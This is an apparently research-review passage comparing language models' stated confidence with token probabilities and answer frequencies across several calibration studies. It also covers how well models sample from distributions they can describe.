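The problem is clearest in the AUROC column. In the bare context, stated confidence is much better than token probability at telling right answers from wrong ones, 0.702 against 0.568. In the "Guess:" context, the token score is ahead, 0.757 against 0.702. The token score's AUROC was higher in the "Guess:" context than in the bare one in all 20 settings. Since AUROC depends only on order, the change of context must have changed how the token score ranks the answers. The AUROC for stated confidence stays at 0.702 because the design keeps the stated numbers fixed, so it doesn't show that stated confidence is robust.

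The ECE column shows little difference between the two contexts because differences in opposite directions cancel in the average. The token score is usually too low in the bare context and always too high in the "Guess:" context, so which error is larger depends on how often the model is right. If every answer received the average score for its context, 0.149 for bare and 0.732 for "Guess:", the errors would be 0.05 and 0.53 for a model that is right 20% of the time, and 0.65 and 0.07 for one that is right 80% of the time. Kim and Kang found a similar pattern. The token score was better calibrated in the "Guess:" context in 8 of the 10 settings where accuracy was above one half, and in none of the settings where accuracy was below one half.

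They therefore compare the stated and token scores within each setting. In the bare context, the two ECE values differed by 0.304 on average, regardless of which was better. Moving to the "Guess:" context changed that difference by 0.287. For AUROC, the average difference was 0.145 and the change was 0.189. Changing the context therefore shifted the difference between the scores by about as much as the difference itself. Counting only reversals in which the 95% interval excluded a tie in both contexts, the change reversed which score had the better ECE in 8 of the 20 settings, and which had the better AUROC in 8. By the raw estimates, the AUROC ranking reversed in 13.

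Kim and Kang tried to correct for the difference between contexts by fitting a curve from token score to actual accuracy in each one. After this correction, the Brier score still differed, at 0.196 in the bare context and 0.170 in the "Guess:" context. Applying a curve fitted in one context to scores from the other made the Brier score worse in all 20 settings, by between 0.05 and 0.15 on average. A company that sends answers scoring below a threshold, such as 0.6, to a human would have to reset the threshold if it changed the prompt.

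The effect also persists in the larger models tested, which had 14 to 72 billion parameters. The average change in those models was at least as large, and the "Guess:" context gave the higher AUROC every time. In base models, the average change was about 0.14 for both measures, and the token score's AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 settings. The base-model results are less reliable because these models often ignored the requested format. Two of the five gave usable replies to only 12% and 16% of the questions.

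### Which part of the prompt matters

The bare and "Guess:" contexts differ in several ways, so Kim and Kang added the differences one by one. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the reply had little effect. An instruction to give only a short guess and no other words had a much larger effect. With the reply starting "Answer:", it raised the AUROC of the token score from 0.549 to 0.722, although it didn't mention confidence. In the "Guess:" version of the experiment, the request for a probability barely changed the ranking, lowering AUROC by 0.002. But it raised the average token score from 0.663 to 0.732, so it affected calibration.

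This is probably because a bare question leaves the form of the reply open. A model may well start its answer to "What is the capital of France?" with "The capital of France is", which leaves little probability for a reply that starts with "Paris". The low score then reflects the model's style more than any doubt about the capital. Telling the model to write only the answer removes most of the alternatives that differ only in form, so the probability of "Paris" depends more on which city the model would name.

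The results of Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, also fit this explanation. They reworded the instruction in ten ways, tested eleven models, and compared the confidence scores wherever the answer kept its meaning. The likelihood of the answer's tokens was fairly stable, with a typical spread of 0.05 or 0.06 between prompts on the two datasets they report in most detail. This is compatible with the larger changes Kim and Kang found, because the element that mattered most in Kim and Kang's experiment was present in every prompt. All ten versions told the model to be concise, with phrases such as "give ONLY the answer". When Kim and Kang started from the short-guess instruction instead of the bare question, they also found much smaller changes, of 0.113 for ECE and 0.050 for AUROC, with no clear reversals.

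Multiple-choice questions restrict the reply in a similar way. When Kim and Kang showed the options and asked for a letter, ECE changed by at most 0.057 between contexts in four of the five models, but by as much as 0.343 on one dataset for Qwen3.5-9B. The AUROC verdict never reversed. Results based only on multiple-choice questions, such as those of Kumar and colleagues, may therefore depend less on the context than results from open questions.

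Answers also tend to get higher token scores in the context where they were written. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers by giving the same models only the short-guess instruction. The two sets had nearly the same average score in the bare context, but in the "Guess:" context, the answers written there scored 0.187 higher. Greedy decoding makes some advantage of this kind likely. When a system uses token scores to check answers from another source, the scores are likely to be lower for that reason alone.

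### No token probability without a context

Every token probability is conditional on a context, so a phrase like "the token probability of the answer" is incomplete unless it specifies the context. Two studies that use different contexts can get opposite results without an error in either.

Studies that compare a model's stated confidence with a score based on token probabilities or repeated samples don't always report whether the prompt used for the score asked for confidence. Kim and Kang examined twelve such studies, which used fifteen methods between them. The score came from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence in nine methods and from one that did in six. The papers stated this for eleven methods, and Kim and Kang inferred it from the description for the other four. They chose the studies by a targeted search and a single person rated them, so the counts show that practice varies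 but not how common each practice is.

No context is neutral, but some suit a given purpose better. If a program must decide whether to show a model's answer or hold it back, the natural choice is the prompt that produced the answer. Of the three contexts, only this one has any connection with how often the model would give the same answer if asked again, and the connection is loose because Kim and Kang's score is a geometric mean over tokens. In this context, the token score ranked answers somewhat better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC 0.055 higher on average. This result covers short factual answers in English from small open models that didn't reason first. Kim and Kang leave closed models and longer answers to future work.

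### What the stated number responds to

A stated probability also has a context, which includes the answer that the model is rating. To test the answer's effect, Kim and Kang wrote an answer of their own choosing after "Guess:" and had the model fill in only the probability. The procedure itself seems to have little effect, since about 97% of the stated probabilities stayed exactly the same when they put back the model's own answer.

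The models' stated confidence in a correct answer depended on its wording. TriviaQA, one of the datasets, lists several accepted forms of each answer, and confidence was on average 0.114 higher for the standard form than for the first alternative listed. The models also tend to use the standard form themselves. It matched 77% of their correct answers, compared with 18% for the alternative. Token probabilities are known to be split between different wordings of the same answer, and stated confidence shows a milder form of this effect.

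Whether the answer was right made less difference than that. The models gave the correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The two answers got the same confidence in 46% of these pairs, and the wrong answer got more in 22%. When Kim and Kang used the alternative wording on TriviaQA, the wrong answers got slightly more confidence overall. Absurd answers, taken from unrelated questions, got 0.18 on average, compared with 0.76 for plausible wrong answers.

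On questions that a model had answered incorrectly, it gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the correct one, and 0.044 more than another model's wrong answer. The prompt contained no information about who had written the answer, so the model may have repeated the same mistake when judging the answer rather than favored its own writing.

Xia and colleagues saw the same insensitivity with answers the models had sampled themselves. They measured how much more a method's scores differ between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. On two datasets, this gap was 0.03 and 0.07 for stated confidence, and 0.17 and 0.20 for token likelihood. So a model that samples "1912" and then "1915" for the same date will often give both nearly the same percentage, though at most one can be right. Stated confidence of this kind mostly tracks how hard the question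 is. That can still give a decent AUROC over many questions, because models get hard questions wrong more often, but it doesn't help to choose between two answers to the same question.

### What remains of the earlier findings

The low correlation on single questions seems fairly robust. Kumar and colleagues read the token score after a prompt that didn't mention confidence, and Ni and colleagues read it after one that did. Both used the prompt that produced the answer and restricted the form of the reply, so the low figures are unlikely to come from variation in how a model words an unrestricted answer. Coarse confidence scales lower the correlations somewhat, but not enough to explain values of 0.2 or 0.3. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) supports the finding with evidence that activations just after the answer explain a good deal of the variation in stated confidence that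 token probabilities don't.

Stated confidence is also too high in most of these experiments. In Kim and Kang's models, it averaged 0.91 for right answers and 0.81 for wrong ones. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports larger excesses in five models, whose average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their average token probability on the same questions. Stated confidence was still higher than both in every model when a differently worded prompt asked for a percentage. The token probabilities were too high as well. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, was right 16% of the time and had an ECE of 0.50 for its token probabilities and 0.78 for its stated confidence. But Lin and colleagues' GPT-3, after its special training, was underconfident on the questions with many right answers.

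It is harder to say that either score is better in general. Ni and colleagues preferred token probabilities. Tian and colleagues preferred stated ones, but compared them with frequencies from ten samples. Lin and colleagues found that each score did better on one of their two test sets, and Kim and Kang got both results from the same answers. When Kim and Kang also varied whether they scored the whole answer or only its first token, they had six ways to make the comparison, and in 17 of the 20 settings these six didn't all favour the same score by AUROC. Accepting only exact matches as correct also changed the ECE comparison, by 0.181 in the bare context but by only 0.005 in the "Guess:" context.

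### Forecasts

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions with known answers. Forecasts are a harder test because the model can't have memorized the outcome. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) measured both stated confidence and token probabilities on the same forecasting questions. They made 1,613 pairs of news items and yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people publish probabilities for future events. Six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters made a forecast before and after seeing the news. The stated forecast was a score from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1. The token score was the average probability of the tokens in the model's answer.

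Yuan and colleagues compared the change in each score with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast over the same period. They used the community's forecast rather than the eventual outcome because unlikely events sometimes happen, and a forecaster who called one unlikely wasn't necessarily wrong. A score counted as correct if it moved in the same direction as the community's forecast, or if neither changed. The best model was correct 35% of the time with its stated scores and 34% with its token scores. The stated scores did better in all six models, but always by less than one percentage point, and the researchers conclude that neither kind of score is clearly better.

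Both channels did poorly at a task that the models could partly do when asked differently. When the researchers asked one 8-billion-parameter model directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, it agreed with the community 49% of the time, compared with 34% for its stated scores. The numbers evidently didn't reflect some of the model's information about direction.

The near tie between the channels is hard to interpret because the two scores measure different things. The stated score is the chance the model gives that the event will happen, while the token score, as the paper defines it, is the probability of whichever answer the model wrote. Suppose a model first writes "Yes" with a probability of 0.6 and then, after news that makes the event less likely, writes "No" with a probability of 0.9. Its token score rises from 0.6 to 0.9, although the probability it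 gives to "Yes" falls from 0.6 to about 0.1. The researchers also ignored changes of less than 0.05 in the token score but counted every change in the stated score. For a like-for-like comparison, they would need to compare the stated chance of the event with the probability of "Yes" at the point where the model answers, in both forecasts.

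## Stated confidence compared with how often the answer recurs

When a model says it is 90% sure of an answer, that normally means the answer has a 90% chance of being right. We can also read it as a prediction that the model would give the same answer in about nine of ten fresh attempts. The two numbers don't have to match, because a model can repeat a wrong answer. But if a model gives one date half the time and another date the other half, it can't sensibly be 90% sure of each.

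Few experiments directly test whether a model's stated confidence in an answer matches how often that answer recurs across samples. Ghosh and colleagues did, and found almost no correlation in small models. Most studies compare each measure with whether the answers are correct. This shows which measure is better calibrated, but gives only indirect evidence of whether the two agree.

### Ten samples in place of token probabilities

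The best-known comparison favours stated confidence. Tian and colleagues tested five models on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which people wrote to catch models repeating common misconceptions. They measured frequency as the share of their ten samples that gave the most common answer. To get a stated probability, they asked either for one guess and the chance that it was right, or for four guesses with a probability each, from which they kept the most probable. The table gives the ECE for three of the models.

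| | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, answer frequency | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| GPT-3.5, stated, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| GPT-3.5, stated, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, answer frequency | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| GPT-4, stated, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| GPT-4, stated, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1, answer frequency | 0.074 | 0.216 | 0.432 |
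| Claude 1, stated, one guess | 0.049 | 0.265 | 0.440 |
| Claude 1, stated, four guesses | 0.075 | 0.151 | 0.372 |

The stated probability with one guess had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 comparisons across five models and three datasets. Outside TriviaQA its advantage was usually small, and the large gains came from asking for four guesses. Tian and colleagues liken this to the psychological finding that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives first.

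Stated confidence had no such lead in sorting good answers from bad. Tian and colleagues measured this by averaging accuracy as the set of answers kept grows from only the most confident to all of them. By that measure, frequency beat the single stated guess in 7 of the 15 comparisons, including all three for Claude 1. A method also scores higher if it chooses better answers, so the measure doesn't test ranking alone.

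Tian and colleagues calculate their frequencies from the ten samples, as their methods section makes clear, but they call them "conditional probabilities" and, in one figure caption, "log probabilities". Later papers have taken these terms literally. For example, *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) describes the comparison as one with token-level probabilities.

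The samples were grouped by meaning, so the result doesn't show that stated confidence beats the token score of one particular string. For the two Claude models, the default settings also included a top-p threshold of 0.7, which can raise the frequencies.

Taking the most common of ten answers adds its own upward bias. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the more common one will make up 62% of ten samples on average, or 59% of 20, because chance usually puts one of them ahead. Tian and colleagues tried 20 samples with GPT-3.5 and saw no meaningful improvement in calibration, so this bias probably explains little of the gap there.

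### When agreement among samples does better

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that models mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, whatever the question. In one condition, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was an excellent 0.064, but its stated confidences were no help in finding the mistakes because they were all the same.

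Agreement, meaning how often the answer appears among the samples, was better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. With GPT-3.5 reasoning step by step and five samples per question, its AUROC averaged 0.73 over five datasets, compared with about 0.56 for a single stated number. Much of the gain came from GSM8K, where the AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.927. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need some general knowledge, it rose only from 0.598 to 0.608. Without GSM8K, the averages are 0.68 for agreement and 0.56 for the stated number.

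The lead on arithmetic probably arises because mistakes tend to produce different wrong numbers, while correct workings all produce the same one. On a yes-or-no question, two unrelated mistakes can both lead to "no", so wrong answers don't vary in this way.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Xiong and colleagues also tried the prompt that asks for several guesses, with one reply per question. In their data too, a stated probability with alternatives was about as well calibrated as agreement (its average ECE was slightly better, at 0.178 against 0.187), but it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.652 against 0.730). Tian and colleagues mostly emphasized calibration and used recall questions, whereas Xiong and colleagues included problems that have to be worked out.

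Combining the two signals should help if they carry different information, so Xiong and colleagues weighted each sampled answer by its stated confidence. Suppose three samples say A, with confidences of 90%, 90% and 80%, and two say B, with 60% and 50%. Counting the samples gives A a score of 0.60, while weighting them gives it 260/370, or 0.70. With GPT-4, weighting raised the AUROC on five of six datasets. On the sixth, GSM8K, it lowered the AUROC from 0.844 to 0.410, which is worse than chance, and the average across datasets was 0.669 with or without weighting. Another method, which fits a distribution to the order of the guesses in each reply, cut the average ECE from 0.120 to 0.069 and left the AUROC almost unchanged. What the model states in its reply evidently adds some information about the overall level of accuracy, but using it can make results worse on some tasks.

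### A hundred answers to each question

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how often an answer recurs, and five give a less precise one. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, asked each question 100 times. Their benchmark, OpenAI's SimpleQA, contains 4,326 short questions that each have a single answer, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. For four OpenAI models, they plotted accuracy against the model's stated confidence and, separately, against the frequency of its most common answer at temperature 1.

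In the first plot, accuracy rose with stated confidence but stayed well below it for all four models. In the second plot, accuracy also rose with frequency, and the two were roughly equal for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Answers that o1-preview gave in 60 of 100 attempts were right about 60% of the time. Together, the plots imply that o1-preview's stated confidence was higher, on average, than the rate at which its answers recurred.

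Wei and colleagues grouped answers only if the strings matched, and a third of the correct answers are dates, which have several common formats. Grouping by meaning would raise the frequencies, perhaps above o1-preview's accuracy. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from earlier OpenAI models was wrong. Choosing questions that models fail makes those models and their close relatives look overconfident on both measures, so it can't explain the difference between the plots.

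*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reused SimpleQA's confidence prompt on post-2024 models from several developers and again found consistently high stated confidence in incorrect answers. When a model declined to answer, its stated confidence was almost always near zero. Stated confidence therefore added little information beyond whether the model had answered.

### Faithful calibration

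In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) test whether a model's statements match its samples, regardless of whether the answers are correct. They call a reply faithful if the confidence it expresses matches how consistent the model's answers are when it is asked repeatedly. They study ordinary wording, including hedges such as "I think" and "probably", because most people don't ask a chatbot for percentages.

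They define two quantities, each between 0 and 1. The first is the model's intrinsic confidence in an assertion *A*. The researchers sample *k* more answers, in practice 20, and count how many contradict *A*:

$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[A \text{ contradicts } A_i]$$

The second is decisiveness, the probability that a reader would assign to *A* being true from the reply's wording alone. Another language model, Gemini Ultra, estimated decisiveness and judged the contradictions. On 100 examples, the confidence scores based on its judgments correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels. For a reply with one assertion, faithfulness is 1 minus the absolute difference between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence.

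Suppose a model replies "The bridge opened in 1932", with a decisiveness of 1. Of 20 further answers, 12 are compatible with 1932 and 8 name another year, so the intrinsic confidence is 0.6 and the faithfulness is also 0.6. If the model had written "It probably opened in 1932", with a decisiveness of 0.7, the faithfulness would have been 0.9. Needless hedging also lowers faithfulness: if all 20 answers had agreed on 1932, the unhedged reply would have scored 1 and the hedged one 0.7.

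Intrinsic confidence is similar to answer frequency, but it is based on how many samples contradict an answer rather than how many repeat it. For example, the answer "in the 1930s" would have an intrinsic confidence of 1 if every sampled year fell in that decade, even if no sample used those words.

The average of these scores over many questions would depend on how easy the questions are. For a model that never hedges, average faithfulness equals average intrinsic confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the replies into ten equally wide bins by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness in each bin, and give every bin the same weight. The result is the conditional mean faithful generation score, or cMFG. A model that never hedges scores about 0.05 in the lowest bin and 0.95 in the highest, and its average across the ten bins is 0.5.

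Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording has no relation to its confidence. This is right for a model that is always fully decisive, but other wording that ignores confidence can score higher. If every reply has the same decisiveness *d*, the score is

$$1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

| Decisiveness of every reply | cMFG |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 |
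| 0.5 | 0.75 |

A model that attached "probably" to everything it wrote would have a cMFG of about 0.7, even though the word wouldn't show which answers were less certain. So a cMFG of 0.5 is bad, but 0.7 isn't by itself evidence that stated confidence is related to how often an answer recurs.

The 2024 results were bad even by the looser reading. Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions people had typed into Google and on PopQA, which covers many obscure people and works. With an ordinary prompt, the models didn't hedge at all, although even the most consistent of them had an average intrinsic confidence of only about 0.8 on PopQA. They scored between 0.52 and 0.57. An instruction to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra's PopQA score to 0.70, the highest in the study. But decisiveness and intrinsic confidence remained weakly correlated, because the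 models hedged on some consistent answers and were decisive about some inconsistent ones. Milder wording overall could explain much of the increase.

Two years later, Yona, Geva and Matias put leading models in almost the same range, 0.5 to 0.7, in a May 2026 position paper, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. This is a one-sentence summary, not a new measurement, and the table above shows that wording unrelated to confidence could produce any score in that range. A rank correlation avoids this problem because softening every reply equally doesn't change it. *MetaFaith* (2025), a larger study of the same question, calculates both the cMFG and a rank correlation between intrinsic confidence and decisiveness.

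### Do uncertainty words have a stable meaning for the model?

These scores depend on how a human reader would understand a hedge, but a model might use hedges differently. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever nine out of ten samples agreed, readers would misunderstand it, but someone who knew the habit could read the word as 0.9. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for such habits in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each hedge, they calculated the average intrinsic confidence of the sentences in which a model used it, and they treated the absence of a hedge as another marker.

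They then used each marker's average to predict the intrinsic confidence of new sentences with the same marker. Depending on the model, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset, and between 0.12 and 0.29 on questions from a different dataset. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so averages taken from its trivia answers would be a poor guide to the confidence behind its hedges on another subject. In every model, the markers also tended to go with higher intrinsic confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate, though the correlation was only 0.07 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

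A small error doesn't always mean that a model uses its hedges well. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest errors in both tests, but its markers barely differed in average confidence, with a standard deviation of only 8% of the mean. When every marker stands for nearly the same level of confidence, that level is easy to predict and the choice of marker conveys little.

The order of the markers, such as whether "certainly" ranks above "probably", seemed more stable across datasets than their exact levels. In most of the models, the rank correlation between datasets was at least 0.68. But when Liu and Cohan repeated the analysis using only sentences that contained a hedge, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. It stayed at about 0.78 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Most models' stability therefore came largely from the difference between hedging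 and not hedging, so a reader can learn much less from which hedge such a model picks than from whether it hedges at all.

### Attempts to make the two match

One could train a model to state the number that repeated sampling would give. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried something close to this with Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers. He registered his method and success criteria before collecting the evaluation data. For each of 2,000 trivia questions, he sampled ten answers and converted the number of correct answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He then trained the model to write its most common answer followed by the target confidence.

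The registered experiment failed, with the AUROC of stated confidence falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. It failed because Cacioli had kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was correct, to avoid training it on wrong answers. Nearly all of those had high targets, so the model could meet the targets by always writing a high number.

Without the filter, the AUROC rose to 0.774 on questions outside the training set. (The paper reports a paired gain of 0.168, which doesn't match the difference of 0.220 between the two reported values.) A control model, trained on the same answers with the targets shuffled, stayed at 0.501, so the gain depended on the targets. But Cacioli tried this version only after seeing the first one fail, used one model and one random seed, and calls it exploratory. The trained model almost always wrote either 5%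 or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it wrote 5% and 77% of the time when it wrote 95%, so it had learned to sort answers into two groups, but the percentages it gave them were too extreme. Its accuracy was 49.7%, still well below its starting accuracy.

The paper describes the targets as self-consistency, but they count correct answers, so calculating them requires the answer key. If the model gave the same wrong answer all ten times, its answer frequency would be 100% and its target 5%. Cacioli's reported AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-sample signal also comes from counting correct answers. It shows that when all ten samples are correct, another attempt usually is too. It doesn't show that agreement among samples can identify correct answers almost perfectly.

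In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) explicitly compare a model's stated probability of answering a question correctly with a target, the share of its answers that are correct over repeated attempts at that question. They point out that the model can't compute this share by itself, since someone has to supply the correct answer. Developers can reward a model for stating a probability close to it. Measuring how often an answer recurs needs no outside information, so a model could in principle learn to report that frequency from its own samples alone.

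A single percentage also leaves out the alternatives. In the bridge example, a reader can't tell from "60% sure it was 1932" whether the other samples agreed on 1934 or named eight different years. *SelfReflect* (2025) tests whether a model can describe its whole spread of answers in a sentence or two, such as "most likely 1932, but possibly 1934". This is a different task from sampling from a distribution described in the prompt, because the model isn't shown the distribution it has to describe. The metric gives a summary a good score if, roughly, someone who has only the summary could predict the answers as well as someone who has seen the samples.

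The researchers tested 20 models and found that explicitly drawing independent samples first made honest summaries of a model's output distribution possible. This is useful in practice, but it takes more than one call, and stated confidence is attractive because it takes only one. It also makes the task easier, because the model is given the sampled answers and no longer needs any access to its own output distribution.

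### The same mistake in every sample

If a model repeats the same misconception in every sample, its stated confidence will be high and wrong even if it perfectly matches the answer's frequency. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite such misconceptions. In the experiments by Tian and colleagues, the ECE of answer frequency was between 0.405 and 0.451 on that dataset for all five models, compared with 0.074 to 0.151 on TriviaQA. Stated confidence did only slightly better when the model made a single guess. Cacioli's data suggest that small models often fail consistently on ordinary trivia too. Gemma got none of ten attempts right on 36.5% of the training questions, although the counts don't record how often the ten wrong answers were the same.

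Sampling-based measures are still among the better ways to find errors, but they separate right answers from wrong ones imperfectly. Yona, Geva and Matias collected published AUROC values for confidence signals on factual questions and found most of them between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy, one of these signals, averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. To show what such values mean for a user, they simulated a model that gets 25% of questions wrong and has a well-calibrated confidence score with an AUROC of 0.71. Withholding its least confident answers until wrong answers fell to 5% of all questions would also withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28% of them.

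They conclude that developers should adopt a more modest target, in which "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" means that it might well give a conflicting one. They call the errors that a model repeats consistently "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can remove. The advantage of this target is that it requires only information inside the model, whereas knowing when a stable answer is false may require information that the model doesn't have.

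Stated confidence that matches how often an answer recurs may not tell users whether the answer is right, which is what they generally want to know. Take a model that gives the same answer every time to each of 100 questions and is right on 70 of them. If it states 100% confidence throughout, it matches its answer frequencies exactly, but its ECE is 0.30. If it states 70% throughout, its ECE is 0, but its stated confidence is always 30 percentage points below the answer frequency. No single number would match both the frequency and the accuracy, and training the model to match one would move it away from the other.

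## Describing a distribution and sampling from it

If a prompt tells a model to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, or to imitate the replies to a real survey, the correct distribution is known, whereas nobody knows in advance how often a model should give each answer to a trivia question. Researchers can then compare the model's stated, token-level and sampled probabilities with the correct distribution as well as with each other. In such tests, models usually state the distribution fairly well, but their token probabilities and sampled answers concentrate on one option.

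### Three ways to express a distribution of opinions

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) tested how well models could reproduce how a particular group of people, such as Democrats or women, had answered multiple-choice questions. The questions came from surveys of Americans, surveys covering many countries, and a new survey on which books people would like to read. They got a distribution from the models in three ways: reading the token probabilities of the option letters, telling the model to write a string of 30 answers drawn from the group's distribution, and asking it to state a percentage for each option. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers, where 0 is a perfect match.

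| | Stated percentages | String of 30 answers | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, temperature-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – |

Giving every option an equal share, which requires no knowledge of the group, would have produced an error of 0.363, and the unscaled token probabilities did worse. Flattening the distribution by temperature scaling halved GPT-4's error, so its token probabilities held useful information about which answers were popular but were much too concentrated. Scaling barely helped Llama 3. The temperature used was evidently not the best one for this task, because a high enough temperature would have brought Llama 3's error down to 0.363.

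Meister and colleagues define the "knowledge-to-simulation gap" as the percentage by which the error of the 30-answer string exceeds the error of the stated percentages. For GPT-4 it is 0.278/0.229 − 1, or 21%, and across the five models it ranges from 9% to 44%. Chance may explain part of the gap, since 30 random draws from the true distribution would have an error of 0.115. The string also isn't a set of independent samples, because each letter depends on the letters before it. Replacing the string with GPT-4's unscaled token probabilities increases the gap to 140%.

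They also ran a simpler test that required no knowledge of anyone's opinions. The prompt described a biased coin, including its probability of heads, and told the model to flip it. The token probabilities of "H" and "T" were far from those given in the prompt. The model's stated probabilities and its strings of 30 flips came much closer.

### Drawing from a 70/30 split

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) studied this failure in more detail in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. In 200 separate calls at temperature 1, they told GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. A perfect sampler would have chosen A about 140 times, but GPT-4o chose it all 200 times. When they swapped the two probabilities, it chose B all 200 times, so its choice did depend on the stated probabilities. Another prompt asked for 1 and 5 half the time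 each and never for 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o always answered 1, which satisfied the ban on 2, 3 and 4 but not the even split between 1 and 5.

Each answer here is a single token sampled at temperature 1, so its frequency has to approach its token probability. The logits bear this out. The logit for A was 14.75 higher than the logit for B, which makes A about 2.5 million times as probable. For a 70/30 split, the difference should be ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Raising the temperature would shrink the difference, but the temperature needed is

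$$T = \frac{14.75}{\ln(0.7/0.3)} \approx 17$$

and OpenAI's interface allowed at most 2, at which B would still turn up only once in about 1,600 draws. Without the instruction about probabilities, the difference between the logits was just 6.50. So telling GPT-4o the odds made its distribution more lopsided, as if 70% were a reason to choose A rather than a proportion to reproduce.

GPT-4o was no better at choosing at random when the prompt specified no odds. It answered 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 7 in 97% of calls when asked for one from 1 to 10. When the prompt ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls.

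Because of these habits, it doesn't help to have the model write down a random number between 0 and 1 and then choose A if the number is below 0.7. On the 70/30 task, GPT-4o applied the rule correctly every time, but all its numbers were between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. On two of the tasks with five options, it usually gave an answer that didn't follow from the number it wrote.

### One draw per call, or the whole distribution at once

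Jang and colleagues compared ten prompts on five target distributions: a fair coin, the 70/30 split, and three distributions over five options. In eight of the prompts, they asked GPT-4o for one draw per call. These included the plain request, the random-number procedure, and prompts in which they told the model how lopsided its past answers had been, named the bias outright, or showed it 20 example draws in the right proportions. The eight prompts' average errors ranged from 0.43 to 0.52.

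The other two prompts asked for the whole distribution in a single call, either as a list of 20 draws or as a stated probability for each option. Both had an average error of 0.03. The researchers measured the error of the stated probabilities by having ordinary software make 200 draws from them. Even 200 draws from exactly the right distributions would be off by about 0.04 on average, so GPT-4o's stated probabilities may have been exactly right.

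The lists of 20 were accurate because GPT-4o constructed them to have the right proportions. It wrote the items in nearly the same order in every list for a given target, whereas the order of random lists would have varied. Its coin flips also mostly alternated between heads and tails. When Jang and colleagues shortened the list to a single item, GPT-4o failed as badly as before, with an error of 0.30 on the 70/30 split.

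These results are weak evidence about GPT-4o's knowledge, because the prompt contained the target distribution and the model only had to copy it to describe it. Jang and colleagues accept that describing a distribution is easier than sampling from it, but argue that the contrast still matters in practice because simulations of survey respondents rely on sampling.

### Survey answers

Jang and colleagues' survey experiment is a better test of knowledge because the prompt didn't contain the right distribution. It used 100 questions with five-point answer scales from Pew Research Center surveys. The usual way to simulate a survey is to describe a person's race, sex, age, education, income and party in the prompt and have the model answer as that person. Jang and colleagues pooled the answers of 100 such personas and got an average error of 0.46 against the real results. When they instead asked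 GPT-4o once per question for the percentages in the population, the error was 0.22.

They also asked the same persona the same question 50 times, for 100 combinations of persona and question. In 57 of these, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. The answers from different personas didn't add up to the right totals, although they could have even if each persona's answer never varied. Choosing personas to match the people who had answered each question didn't reduce the error.

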